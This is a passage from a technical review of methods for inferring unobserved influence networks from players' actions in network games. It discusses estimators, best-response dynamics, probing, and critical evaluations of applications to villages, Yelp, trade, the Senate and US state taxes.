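1. Minimise the sum of the squared moment conditions plus an elastic net penalty, which combines an ℓ1 penalty with a squared penalty on the links.
2. Repeat with an ℓ1 penalty that is heavier on links that were weak in the first step. The penalty on each link is divided by its first estimate raised to the power 2.5, so a link first estimated at 0.1 has a penalty about 56 times as heavy as one estimated at 0.5.
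3. Keep only the links that are still non-zero, and estimate their strengths again without a penalty.

The second step matters because the first step's ℓ1 penalty is the same for every network without negative links. As in Leng and colleagues' method, this happens because the total link weight is fixed. For given β, θ and δ, the unobserved part is linear in G, so a fast algorithm can find the links. A separate search estimates those three parameters. A standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of links sets the strength of the penalties.

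The identification theory doesn't assume a sparse network, but this estimator works best with one. Roughly, the number of players times the number of rounds must be much larger than the number of links. The simulations include a high-school friendship network with 70 students and about 366 links, where five rounds give only 350 observed actions.

### Results on simulated data

De Paula and colleagues simulated two artificial networks of 30 players and two real ones, the high-school network and a network of family ties among 65 households in an Indian village. In one artificial network, each player responds to exactly one other player, chosen at random. In the other, two party leaders each influence half of their party's members. The true values were β = 0.3, θ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, and the number of rounds ranged from 5 to 150. The 2020 version reports 1,000 runs for each setting.

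The paper's introduction reports that the method found most links with only five rounds and set over 85% of non-links to zero. In the detailed results, that share is above 95% for every network. But non-links are so common that even a small error rate matters. In the high-school network, mistaking 5% of them for links would add about 220 false links.

The figures for true links cover only strong links, those with a strength above 0.3. With five rounds, the method found over 70% of these in the random network, and with 25 rounds it found at least 85% in all four networks. Weak links were much harder to detect. In the high-school network, where about 80% of links are weak, the method missed most links weaker than 0.5 with 25 rounds, and even with 150 rounds it didn't detect those weaker than 0.25. One set of estimates recovered only 30% of all links in the high-school network and half of those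 in the village network.

When the method misses weak links, it also overestimates the weights of the links it finds, because each player's incoming weights must add up to 1. It reported 113 strong links in the high-school network, which has 61, but it did identify the three students who influenced the most others. The estimates of β and δ were also biased with few rounds, although the bias shrank quickly as rounds were added.

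In the village, supplying the method with the links of just the three, five or ten most influential households improved all the measures of accuracy. De Paula and colleagues also applied the method to tax setting by US states and inferred a network very different from the map of neighbouring states.

### Other ways to recover links

Manresa (2014), in *Estimating the Structure of Social Interactions Using Panel Data*, studies a simpler problem in which players respond to one another's characteristics but not actions. With β = 0, Π is θI + δG, so its off-diagonal entries are the links multiplied by δ. Her method, the Pooled Lasso, is designed for cases where the structure of interactions is stable and a few individuals affect others much more than the rest. If players also respond to one another's actions, the entries of Π include indirect effects too.

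Christiern Rose allowed for responses to actions in a 2015 doctoral thesis, which de Paula and colleagues discuss. His approach uses sparsity to identify the network and not just to estimate it. If players i and j have no link, x_j can affect player i only through the actions of i's neighbours, which gives

Π_ij = β Σ_k G_ik Π_kj.

In the line of three with β = 0.5, for example, a subsidy of 1 to player 3 raises player 1's action by 0.5 and player 2's by 1. If we know that players 1 and 3 have no link, we can infer that player 2's influence on player 1 is 0.5. Rose observes that if the network is sparse enough, any two networks that fit the data must have some unlinked pairs in common, and those pairs can help determine the parameters. De Paula and colleagues note that the remaining conditions may be hard to check by computer because they concern many parts of Π.

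All these methods take the network as given, but people may choose their links with the game in mind, as when legislators cultivate colleagues who can help them pass bills. Battaglini, Patacchini and Rainone (2022), in *Endogenous Social Interactions with Unobserved Networks*, model both how links form and the behaviour that follows. They propose an equilibrium concept that yields a unique prediction under testable conditions. They estimate the model using approximate Bayesian computation, which generally means simulating data from many possible parameter values and keeping the values whose simulated data resemble the real data.

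Battaglini and colleagues used this method to recover social links among members of the US Congress from their observed outcomes alone. This is harder than de Paula and colleagues' task because the network can respond to the players' incentives. The additional information comes from the theory of how links form, so the recovered links are only as reliable as that theory.

### Average effects without links

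Many datasets cover a large number of small groups, each observed only once. A school survey might record every pupil's test score, class and family background, but not their friends. *Social Networks with Unobserved Links* (Lewbel, Qu and Tang, 2023) shows how to estimate β, θ and δ from such data, though it doesn't recover who is linked with whom in any class.

They assume that each class's network is a random draw from the same unknown distribution, and they regress pupils' scores on the characteristics of everyone in the class. For a characteristic k, the average response matrix across classes is

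μ_k = θ_k E(M) + δ_k E(MG), with M = (I − βG)⁻¹,

where E means the average over all possible networks. The same two unknown matrices, E(M) and E(MG), appear for every characteristic. Since M(I − βG) = I, some weighted combination of the response matrices for two characteristics must equal the identity matrix. Lewbel and colleagues find the weights that achieve this, which tell them how β relates to the θs and δs without requiring any individual network.

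The weights leave some ambiguity, so the analyst needs further restrictions. It would help if one characteristic affected only the pupil who has it and another affected only that pupil's friends. A characteristic of the second kind would be unusual, so Lewbel and colleagues also show how to use several types of group, such as small and large classes, if some parameters are the same in each.

In data from a Tennessee experiment on class size, the estimated β is 0.85 in small classes and 0.92 in large ones. When each pupil's incoming links add up to 1, raising every pupil's private benefit by one unit would raise every score by 1/(1 − β), or about 7 units in small classes and 12 in large ones. These large multipliers depend on the strong assumption that friendships are unrelated to pupils' characteristics and to the unobserved causes of their scores. The method can allow friendships to depend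 on some measured characteristics, but not on an unmeasured trait, such as ambition, that also affects scores.

Recent work often starts from incomplete network data. Boucher and Houndetoungan (2025), in *Estimating Peer Effects Using Partial Network Data*, consider surveys that sample only some links, limit how many friends people can name, or record links incorrectly. They show that researchers can estimate peer effects without knowing the actual network if they have a reliable estimate of the probability distribution of networks. In data on US school students' grades, they find that errors in the network data strongly bias estimated peer effects downwards.

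Two papers address unobserved differences between groups. *Social Interactions Models with Latent Structures* (2026) takes the friendships in each school as known and estimates which schools belong to the same hidden cluster. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) considers groups whose members share an unobserved influence, such as a good school. Comparing different types of people in the same group cancels this influence and narrows the range of possible interaction effects, but does not fully determine them.

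## What is gained by watching players adjust or by nudging them?

An equilibrium is a resting point, so equilibrium actions don't show how the players got there. If the analyst also sees them adjusting, the order of events is evidence about who responds to whom. Most work on this question assumes that each player looks at what the others did in the last period and plays the best response to it. In the linear-quadratic game this gives

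a(t+1) = b + G a(t),

where a(t) is the list of actions in period t. Here G includes the peer-effect strength β, so G_ij is the rise in player i's best action when player j's action rises by 1.

### Differences between periods

If private benefits stay the same, subtracting one period's equation from the next removes them:

a(t+1) − a(t) = G (a(t) − a(t−1)).

The analyst can then estimate G by regressing each change on the previous change. This works for one-way influence, and the private benefits can take any constant values.

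The three players are again in a line, with influences of 0.5 between neighbours. Player 1 has a private benefit of 1, the others have none, and everyone starts at zero.

| Period | Actions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (1.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0, 0.25) |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.75, 0.25) | (0, 0.25, 0) |

After player 1 moves by 1, only player 2 responds, moving by 0.5, so player 1 influences player 2 with a strength of 0.5 and has no direct influence on player 3. Player 2's move then reveals how strongly player 2 influences the other two. In period 3, players 1 and 3 move together, but the analyst already knows player 1's influence and can subtract its effect from the next change and attribute the rest to player 3. Five periods therefore determine the whole network, whereas the equilibrium the players are approaching,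 (1.5, 1, 0.5), would not determine any of it on its own.

Some starting points are less informative. If everyone has a private benefit of 1, players 1 and 3 make identical moves in every period, so the analyst learns only that their influences on player 2 add up to 1.

Later periods also add less information as play settles. In the example, the squared changes sum to 1.5 however long the analyst watches, and the first three changes account for 92% of that total. Once the changes are smaller than the errors in the data, further periods add almost no information.

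Play that never settles would be more useful for inference. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2022), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, study games in which players contribute to public goods. They note that many simple learning processes reach an equilibrium when relationships are reciprocal, but may not when relationships are one-sided.

### What an adversary could learn

*Network Learning in Quadratic Games From Best-Response Dynamics* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a threat to privacy. An adversary watches some players, disturbs some players' decisions, and tries to reconstruct the network. *Network Learning from Best-Response Dynamics in LQ Games* (Chen, Ding and Shi, 2023), an earlier conference paper by three members of the team, covers the case where the adversary sees every action. Their real-world example is the use of automated accounts to manipulate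 social media.

Suppose the adversary only watches, and let d be the first change in actions. Chen and colleagues prove that the data determine G if and only if the N vectors d, Gd, G²d, …, Gᴺ⁻¹d are linearly independent, which means that the changes cover every possible direction. Control theorists call this property controllability.

The condition is slightly too strict, because the proof doesn't use the fact that players don't influence themselves. Two players with a mutual influence of 0.5 who start with equal changes always move together, so they fail the condition. But because neither player responds to their own last action, the analyst can still recover both influences.

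Chen and colleagues use a four-player example to illustrate the value of interference. Player 1 influences all the others, player 4 also influences player 3, and there are no other links. Without interference, any movement stops after three changes. Only two of these changes involve anyone other than player 3, which is too few to determine the three possible influences on player 3.

Disturbing players 1 and 2 makes the network identifiable. According to the paper, disturbing players 2 and 4 does not, because nobody influences player 1, so a disturbance elsewhere cannot reach player 1. This is correct if player 1 starts at rest. Otherwise, player 1 moves once, in the first period, and in noiseless data that move is enough to reveal whom player 1 influences.

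The theorem about interference shows only that a suitable rule for disturbing the players exists. Finding the rule could require knowing G, which is what the adversary wants to learn.

Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Subtract the effect of the known disturbances, then regress each change on the previous one with an ℓ1 penalty.
2. Adjust the estimated matrix so that its spectral radius is below 1, as it must be if play is to settle.

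The second step can undo part of the first, because the adjustment can turn exact zeros into small influences. Noise in the changes on both sides of the regression also biases the estimates, even with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks of 100 players, using 15 to 40 periods of play. It recovered the influences more accurately than least squares with a squared penalty or no penalty. Networks that grew around popular players were the hardest to recover. They also simulated play on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, which averaged about 199 households and 1,783 links. The AUC rose as the periods increased from 10 to 70, and fell as they added noise.

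These networks are not quite stable, though, because Chen and colleagues divided each matrix by the size of its largest eigenvalue, which makes the spectral radius exactly 1. Some disturbances then never die out, so the actions keep carrying information that would fade in a stable game.

Ding and colleagues add a method for adversaries who see only some of the players. Timing can help such adversaries. In the earlier example with a missing third player, players 1 and 2 appear to influence each other in equilibrium data. But if player 1 makes a sudden move, player 2 responds after two periods rather than one, which suggests an intermediary.

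### Where to nudge

Xin and colleagues study deliberate nudges, which they call probes. The equation becomes

a(t+1) = b + G a(t) + B u(t),

where u(t) lists the probes in period t and B records which players the analyst can reach. In their electricity example, a probe could be a short-term rebate for selected households. The measured characteristics in the previous section act as natural nudges, but there the analyst sees only the total effect after everyone has adjusted. Here the first response to a nudge comes only from the players whom the nudged player influences directly.

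Xin and colleagues begin by asking when probing can work at all. According to their first theorem, some starting point and some series of probes will reveal G if and only if the matrix

[λI − G, b, B]

has a rank of at least N − 1 for every number λ, real or complex. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The condition matters only when λ is an eigenvalue of G. Each eigenvalue has one or more patterns of movement that grow or shrink at its rate. A well-chosen starting point can separate one pattern per eigenvalue from the rest, and something else has to set the others in motion.

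The theorem says that private benefits can do this. That is right only if the analyst knows them, but Xin and colleagues assume they are unknown. Suppose three players have no links, each has a private benefit of 1, and the analyst can probe only player 1. The condition holds, but players 2 and 3 each move at most once, at the start, so the analyst can't rule out that player 1 responds to both of them and that the two responses cancelled out that one time.

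Leaving b out of the matrix gives a condition that is sufficient even when private benefits are unknown. Under this condition, the three-player line needs no probes if it starts from a suitable point, because its eigenvalues are all different. The five-player ring needs at least one probed player, because it has pairs of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue.

For their main results, Xin and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the probes alone can move the actions in every direction. In the line, probing player 1 is enough, because the effect travels to player 2 and then to player 3. Probing only player 2 isn't enough, even though player 2 is the most central, because players 1 and 3 respond identically and the analyst can't separate their influences on player 2.

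The analyst must directly probe every player whom nobody influences. An analyst who doesn't know the network can't tell which players these are, so the only sure way to meet the condition is to probe everyone.

### Probes that fade

Permanent probing would keep the players away from equilibrium, so Xin and colleagues use random probes that shrink over time, with a standard deviation of t^(−ε/2) in period t. They prove that, without noise, the analyst recovers G exactly after finitely many periods if ε is at most 1/(N + 1). If ε is also above zero, play still converges to the equilibrium.

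Both are possible because the probes shrink much more slowly than the effect of any one probe, which dies out exponentially in a stable game. The distance from equilibrium therefore depends mainly on recent probes, which become ever smaller. But the sum of the probes' variances grows without limit, roughly like T^(1−ε) over T periods. When the analyst only watches, the corresponding total is finite, as with the 1.5 in the line of three.

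The limits on ε make the probes fade extremely slowly. For six players, ε can be at most 1/7, and the simulation uses 0.12. After a million periods, the probes are still 44% of their original size. For the 182 households of the Indian village, ε can be at most 1/183, and the probes would take about 10¹¹⁰ periods to shrink by half. The guarantee of convergence to equilibrium therefore has no practical value for a group of that size.

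Without noise, such persistence is also unnecessary. As soon as the changes cover every direction, the regression is exact and the probes can stop.

### Noisy decisions

When players' decisions include random errors, taking differences no longer works well, because each period's error appears both in the change the analyst wants to explain and in the change used to explain it. Xin and colleagues instead regress the actions themselves on the previous period's actions, and estimate the private benefits along with G.

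They start with least squares and then, like de Paula and colleagues, repeat the estimation with a heavier ℓ1 penalty on influences whose first estimates were small. With more data, the first estimates of absent links approach zero, so the penalty on those links becomes heavy enough to remove them.

If ε is below 1/(3(N + 2)), the estimates converge to the true influences, and from some period onwards the estimated set of links is exactly right. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens, so an analyst can't know whether it has. The players' actions keep fluctuating, and only their average over time approaches the equilibrium.

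In the simulation, six players have 11 one-way links, whose strengths range from 0.09 to 0.18 in absolute value. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. Least squares yields 27 links, while the sparse estimator yields exactly the 11 true ones.

The comparison puts least squares at a disadvantage by having it count any influence above 0.001 in absolute value as a link. The weakest true link is 90 times that strong, so a higher cutoff might have removed many of the false links. The simulation also probes every player, so it doesn't test the harder case where the analyst can reach only a few.

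With enough periods, the analyst could have recovered this network from the errors alone, because each error moves a player a little and the others respond in the next period. The covariance between one period's actions and the next period's equals G times the covariance matrix within a period, so the analyst can solve for G. This works even if influence is one-way and different players' errors are correlated, complications that equilibrium data can't resolve. But without the probes, the analyst would need roughly a thousand times as many periods for the same accuracy, because the errors are far smaller than probes with a standard deviation near 1.

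The calculation requires errors to be unrelated from one period to the next. A long cold spell raises many households' electricity use for weeks, and an analyst who regresses this week's use on last week's could mistake the effect of the weather for influence between households. Random probes avoid this problem because the analyst can restrict the analysis to the changes the probes caused.

### If players adjust differently

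These methods assume that responses are linear, that the analyst knows the size of each probe, and that players think only one period ahead. Apart from Ding and colleagues' extension, they also assume that the analyst sees every action. How often the analyst records actions matters as much. Suppose the players in the line adjust every week, but the analyst records their actions every second week. The regression then estimates G², which has an entry of 0.25 between players 1 and 3 and zeros between neighbours, so the analyst would infer a false link between players 1 and 3 and miss both true links.

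Slow adjustment does less harm because it preserves the ranking of links by strength. If everyone moves only halfway to their best response each period, the regression estimates each influence at half its true size and puts 0.5 on the diagonal, because each player's action depends partly on their own last action. The diagonal therefore shows how quickly people adjust, unless the analyst has forced it to be zero.

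Limits on actions can hide links from small nudges. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) points out that when actions can't be negative, best responses in the linear-quadratic game are linear only up to that limit. Suppose each link in the line has an influence of −0.6 and each player has a private benefit of 1. The equilibrium is (1, 0, 1), because player 2's ideal action would be −0.2. If a nudge lowers player 1's action by 0.2, player 2's ideal action is still negative, so player 2 stays at 0. The same paper describes races and tournaments, where best responses are curved, so the response to a nudge depends on players' current actions.

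People may also act on a simplified picture of the network. In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026), players attend to only some of their neighbours and fit a simple rule to what they experience. Zhu and Han conclude that such players settle at the equilibrium of a different network, in which the ignored links are missing. However, under their formula, the fitted rule correctly predicts the true total influence at equilibrium, which implies that players settle at the same equilibrium as they would in the full network.

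The response to a nudge does change, because players react only to the neighbours they watch until they revise their rules. Players' short-run responses would then reveal whom they pay attention to, while equilibrium data reflect everyone who affects their payoff.

### Evolutionary games

Physicists study a related problem in evolutionary games, where players repeatedly choose between strategies such as cooperating and defecting. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and a player's payoff is the sum of what they earn from each neighbour. The data usually include payoffs, as they do in Barik and Honorio's regression for payoffs of unknown form.

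If the analyst also sees the strategies and knows the payoffs from each pair of strategies, finding the neighbours is a linear problem. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each from their link and every other pair earns nothing. A cooperator who earns 2 must then have exactly two cooperating neighbours. As strategies change from period to period, fewer sets of neighbours fit all the payoffs. Compressed sensing, which researchers applied to such data in 2011, looks for the smallest set that fits, and it can find the neighbours from fewer periods of data than there are players. It needs strategies to keep changing, so the analyst learns nothing more once everyone defects for good.

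In *Deterministic Frequency–Domain Inference of Network Topology and Hidden Components via Structure–Behavior Scaling*, Liang, Fan and Lü (2025) need to observe only the players' payoffs, but they have to disturb one player at a time. They detect whose payoffs change by using a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies.

The method builds on the finding that the strength of a player's payoff signal is proportional to the player's number of neighbours. This is because the signal is measured after play has converged, when everyone uses the same strategy and every link yields the same payoff. A player with twice as many links then receives twice the payoff.

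In simulated games on artificial networks of 100 to 600 players, the method found all the links and ruled out 99.6% of non-links on average. The best of four other methods averaged 67% of links and 65% of non-links. On real networks, again with simulated play, the method found nearly all the links but reported many false ones. It wrongly linked 37% of the unlinked pairs in a network of sheep and 35% in a network of songbirds. Liang and colleagues suggest that the series may have been too short, although their length was already 20 times the number of players.

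## How well do the methods do on real data?

With real behaviour, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows for certain who influenced whom, so researchers compare the inferred network with another record of relationships or judge whether it looks plausible. The table gives AUCs for the four datasets that have a comparison network. The two convex methods are from Leng and colleagues, and NuGgeT is the neural network that Rossi and colleagues train on known networks.

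| Data | Comparison network | Correlation | Graphical lasso | Convex, independent | Convex, homophily | NuGgeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Indian village | Reported friendships | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.576 | – |
| Five Indian villages | Reported friendships | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.632 |
| 500 Yelp communities | Connections between users | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
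| 235 countries | Trade six years earlier | 0.523 | 0.570 | 0.622 | 0.677 | – |

### Indian villages

The first row comes from the village of 182 households, with 31 rounds. Leng and colleagues report that their methods improved on correlation by about 10.7%, meaning that they closed that share of the gap between correlation's AUC and a perfect score. Their AUC was only 0.05 higher than correlation's and about 0.01 higher than the graphical lasso's.

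Even these small gains may be overstated. The paper reports the values of β and the two penalties that performed best, apparently judged against the recorded friendships. An analyst without that record couldn't have chosen them that way.

The best β was 0.1 for the independent version and 2.6 for the homophily version. Leng and colleagues note that both values are positive, which fits their hypothesis of strategic complements. But the second value is 26 times the first, and the AUCs are practically equal, so we can infer almost nothing about the strength of the peer effect from agreement with the friendships.

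Rossi and colleagues used 48 villages from the same survey, each with 77 to 356 households and ten actions. They trained on 40 villages, tuned on three and tested on the other five. On those five, the convex methods did no better than correlation. This suggests that some of their advantage in the single village came from tuning on the true network, although the second test also used fewer actions and a new implementation of the algorithms.

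NuGgeT's lead of 0.05 over the graphical lasso is more credible because the test villages were not used for training or tuning, but there were only five of them. If the two methods' scores were independent, the lead would be about 2.2 times its standard error, which is borderline evidence with so small a sample. Comparing the methods village by village might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only averages. DeepGraph, the other method that learned from the 40 training villages, scored 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

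### What does an AUC of 0.63 mean?

Neither paper gives the density of its friendship networks. If the 182 households averaged nine friends each, there would be 819 links, or about 5% of the 16,471 pairs. With an AUC of 0.63, a random non-link outranks a random link 37% of the time, so on average about 5,800 of the 15,652 non-links would rank above a true link.

An analyst would probably look only at the highest-ranked pairs. The AUC alone doesn't determine how many of these are real links, so the following calculation also assumes that the scores of links and non-links follow bell curves of equal width.

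| AUC | Real links among the top 100 pairs | Real links among the top 819 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5 | 41 |
| 0.576 | 10 | 67 |
| 0.63 | 15 | 92 |
| 0.706 | 27 | 141 |
| 0.90 | 84 | 378 |

At an AUC of 0.63, only 15 of the 100 pairs ranked most likely to be friends are actually friends. That is still three times as many as guessing would find, and about 50% more than plain correlation would find in the same villages. If 9% of pairs were linked, as in the village networks that Chen and colleagues used for their simulations, about 26 of the top 100 would be real links.

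This would save some effort for a survey team deciding which pairs to ask about first, but a planner looking for the most influential household would be working with a network in which most links are wrong.

The real figures could be better or worse than these, since a method might identify a few links confidently and rank the rest almost at random. Neither paper reports how many of its top-ranked pairs were friends.

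### Yelp communities

In the Yelp data, the players are users of the review site, and their actions are their average ratings of 22 categories of business. Rossi and colleagues argue that people gain from giving ratings similar to their friends' because they want to conform. NuGgeT scored 0.706, against 0.680 for the next best method. With 500 test communities, the standard errors are about 0.0035, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

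To build the communities, they weighted each connection between users by the share of business categories that both had rated, then divided the network into clusters, cutting as little of this weight as possible. Of about 27,000 clusters with enough ratings, they kept the 5,000 with the densest ratings. The test therefore covers unusually active groups, formed partly according to which friends review the same kinds of business.

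The paper also doesn't explain how it treats categories that a user has never rated. If a blank counts as a zero, the methods can link users who review the same categories, such as restaurants or hairdressers, whatever ratings they give. Friends who go out together would then be easy to spot even if neither cared what the other thought. They would also tend to give similar ratings because they had eaten the same meals.

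### Trade between countries

For trade, Leng and colleagues treat 235 countries as players and the countries' exports and imports in 2008 as actions. Each of 96 product groups provides one round for exports and one for imports, for a total of 192. They compare the inferred network with trade between pairs of countries in 2002, arguing that earlier trade is a foundation for later decisions. They expect strategic substitutes because trading partners have different supply and demand, so their imports and exports should differ too.

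The homophily version scored 0.677, and its gain over the baselines was the largest in any of the four tests. The best β was −0.7 for this version and −0.6 for the independent version. Leng and colleagues read these negative values as support for strategic substitutes.

But correlation's AUC was 0.523, so trading partners' actions were, if anything, slightly more alike than those of other pairs. Strategic substitutes alone would make them less alike. Homophily, the tendency of similar players to link with each other, could explain the discrepancy, but the covariance of the actions can't confirm this.

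The method may be detecting only the size of each economy, which could be enough to do well because large economies trade with more partners than small ones do. The paper has no baseline that scores each pair by the two countries' total trade. Even a very accurate reconstruction would show only who trades with whom, and two countries can trade heavily without either adjusting its exports in response to the other's.

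### Swiss cantons

Some datasets have no network to compare the inferred one with. Leng and colleagues inferred links between the 26 Swiss cantons from the percentage of voters who supported each of 37 federal initiatives between 2008 and 2012. They then used spectral clustering to group cantons with strong links to one another. Two of the three groups broadly matched the French-speaking and German-speaking cantons. The third consisted of Uri, Schwyz, Nidwalden, Obwalden and Appenzell Innerrhoden, which are among the most conservative cantons.

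These groups would be just as plausible if no canton influenced another, because voters who share a language and a political outlook tend to support the same initiatives. The paper doesn't check whether clustering the correlations would give the same three groups. It also reports a β of 0.6 for one algorithm and 0.67 for the other, without explaining how these values were chosen without a known network to tune against.

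### The US Senate

Honorio and Ortiz tested their models on held-out votes. Counting equilibria for the full Senate is impractical, so they took 20 senators from each of three sessions of Congress, with 613, 380 and 215 votes. They used one third of the votes to fit each model, another to choose the sparsity penalty, and the last to test it, then repeated this with the thirds in every order. Linear influence games gave the test votes a higher probability than Ising models did.

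This result is better evidence than a plausible picture of the network, because a model that had only memorised the first third of the data would have failed the test. It supports the model's overall distribution of votes, but it doesn't single out one network, since many different networks have the same equilibria and would pass equally well. The test also didn't compare the model with one in which senators follow their party and their own views of each bill, without influencing one another.

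Honorio and Ortiz also inferred networks for all 100 senators from 1989 to 2010. In these networks, influence was stronger within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined over time. Party members who share opinions would produce the same pattern even if they did not influence each other. Honorio and Ortiz write that models learned from real data are "impossible to validate", and they rely on what they call anecdotal evidence.

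The paper's discussion of individual senators shows how easy it is to find a story to fit such networks. In a network for the Congress of 2007–09, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Joe Biden had very few outgoing links. The paper suggests that they were busy running for president and that other senior members of their parties exercised influence for them.

Another possible explanation is how the data are coded. Like earlier researchers, Honorio and Ortiz count abstentions as "no" votes. If a senator misses many votes while campaigning, the recorded "no" votes have little to do with what colleagues are doing. The model would tend to give that senator a high threshold, which makes the senator look hard to influence. McCain and Clinton were indeed among the five least influenceable senators in the session that began in January 2008.

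The same part of the paper lists Clinton among the five most influential senators of that Congress, although the other network showed her with few outgoing links. Both can be true, since a few links can be strong, but the two results come from different analyses and give very different impressions of her role.

### Tax setting by US states

The most detailed application is to taxes in 48 US states from 1962 to 2015. Economists have two main explanations for why one state's taxes might affect another's. People and businesses can move to where taxes are lower, and voters can judge their governor by comparing their taxes with those in other states (yardstick competition). Earlier studies usually assumed that states respond to the states they border.

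De Paula and colleagues instead infer the network from two-year changes in taxes, using measured differences between states in income, unemployment and the shares of young and elderly people. The paper's 2020 draft and 2025 article cover the same states and years, but they use different estimation procedures and report different networks.

| | 2020 draft | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred links | 144 | 49 |
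| Inferred links between bordering states | 79 | 9 |
| States that influence no other state | 5 | 20 |
| Delaware | Influences unusually many states | Influences none |
| Tax havens as a group | Especially influential | Less influential |
| Clustering, inferred network | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Clustering, border network | 0.194 | 0.419 |
| Preferred estimate of β | 0.61 | 0.45 |

According to the draft, the strong influence of tax havens might lead to a race to the bottom, in which states keep cutting taxes to compete. In the article, de Paula and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that the weak influence of tax havens eases this concern. Of the tax havens in the article, Delaware, Nevada and New York influence no other state, but Montana is among the four most influential states.

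The estimates of β are more stable. The difference between them is well within the uncertainty, given standard errors of 0.22 in the draft and 0.13 in the article. Both versions also find that states whose governors usually belong to the same party are less likely to be linked. De Paula and colleagues suggest that voters compare their governor with governors of the other party.

The 49 links in the article's network partly reflect a constraint of the method. It requires the weights of each state's incoming links to add up to 1, so each of the 48 states must have at least one influencer, and the method couldn't have found that a state sets its taxes independently. With 49 links, all but one of the states have exactly one influencer.

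The network's sparsity also explains its low clustering. Clustering measures how often two states linked to the same third state are also linked to each other. About 12% of the 49 links are mutual, so ignoring direction leaves 46 connected pairs out of a possible 1,128. If those pairs were random, clustering would be about 0.04, practically the same as the reported 0.042. The border network scores 0.419 because states that share borders naturally form triangles, but the gap between the two scores mostly reflects how few links the method kept. The clustering coefficients also can't be compared between versions, because the border network's more than doubles even though it has 214 links in both.

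A random set of 49 links would include between four and five that join bordering states, so nine is about twice the number expected by chance. The draft's 79 is almost six times the number expected by chance, so geography plays a major role in the draft's network but a small one in the other version's.

Some evidence for the article's result comes from a simulation in which only bordering states influenced each other's taxes. De Paula and colleagues' method found 89% of the strong links and 72% of the weak ones, and added no false ones. So if only bordering states influenced each other and the model were right, the method should have found far more than nine of the border links in the real data. But the simulated taxes followed the model, so they can't show how the method performs when real tax decisions violate its assumptions.

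The article also tracks the network over time by weighting some years more than others and shifting the centre of the weights one year at a time. At least 60% of the links stay the same from one estimate to the next, which de Paula and colleagues describe as relatively high stability. However, the weights are spread over decades, so consecutive estimates use almost the same data. Up to 40% of the links can still change, and many of those changes are probably noise. The article concludes that the network became denser over time, but de Paula and colleagues' draft, which split the data in 1988, found fewer links in the later half.

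The explanations for individual links also depend on which pairs of states are compared. The analysis of what predicts a link includes only pairs that share a border or have an inferred link, so every pair without an inferred link shares a border. Distance is bound to predict links in this sample because all the distant pairs in it have inferred links.

### Is friendship the right answer?

For villages, Yelp and trade, the AUC measures how well the inferred network agrees with one that someone else recorded. The argument for using these recorded networks is that people in them probably influence those they are linked to. Leng and colleagues and Rossi and colleagues both cite research finding that people gain from following social norms and learn those norms from the people around them. If so, friendships should overlap with influence, and a method that finds influence should have an AUC above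 0.5.

But researchers infer a network because the obvious one may be wrong. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that a social or business network may not describe strategic interactions well. De Paula and colleagues go further and define the network by its effect on the outcome, so it might combine friendships, loans and family ties, or match none of them. They also note that reported ties contain errors.

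On that view, a low AUC needn't mean a method has failed. Suppose friendships and influences each cover 819 pairs in the village, and half of the influences are between friends. A method that found every influence and nothing else would have an AUC of only 0.74 when scored against the friendships.

A high AUC needn't mean success either. Wealthier families have more rooms and may be friends with other wealthy families, so a method could find friendships from wealth alone. A new road or a bad harvest could have a similar effect if it changed what one part of the village could afford. Like influence, these factors make friends' houses more alike than strangers', so checking results against the comparison network can't distinguish them from influence.

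The tax study is better protected because it uses measured differences between states and removes nationwide shocks. But a regional slump that raised unemployment in several states and also changed what voters wanted from their governors could still distort its results.

### More convincing tests

Some useful checks need no new data. Researchers could apply the same method to two random halves of the rounds and count how many links appear in both. They could also fit models without influence, which would predict actions from wealth in the villages, party in the Senate or language in Switzerland, and test whether the inferred network improves on their predictions of unseen actions. Honorio and Ortiz tested predictions on held-out data, but did not compare them with those of such a model.

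The village survey comes from research by Banerjee and colleagues on how microfinance loans spread, so it could also be used to test whether the influences inferred from rooms and beds predict who took up a loan after whom. If they predicted this better than the friendships did, the result would be hard to attribute to tuning. Wealth might still explain some of it, since similarly wealthy families may want similar loans.

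The strongest test is to change one player's incentives and see who responds, but none of these studies reports one. De Paula and colleagues calculate what would happen if South Carolina raised its taxes by 10%. Once other states had reacted, South Carolina's own increase would grow to 11.4% under the inferred network, compared with 10.3% under the border network. The average increase across states would be three times as large under the inferred network as under the border network. Nobody has compared these model predictions with an actual tax rise.

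Such a comparison would be informative because the two networks differ in which states should respond first. In the border network, South Carolina directly affects Georgia and North Carolina, while in the inferred network it directly affects Georgia, Virginia, Missouri and Montana. If South Carolina had to raise taxes for a reason of its own, such as a court ruling on school funding, an early response in Montana but not in North Carolina would be evidence for the inferred links.
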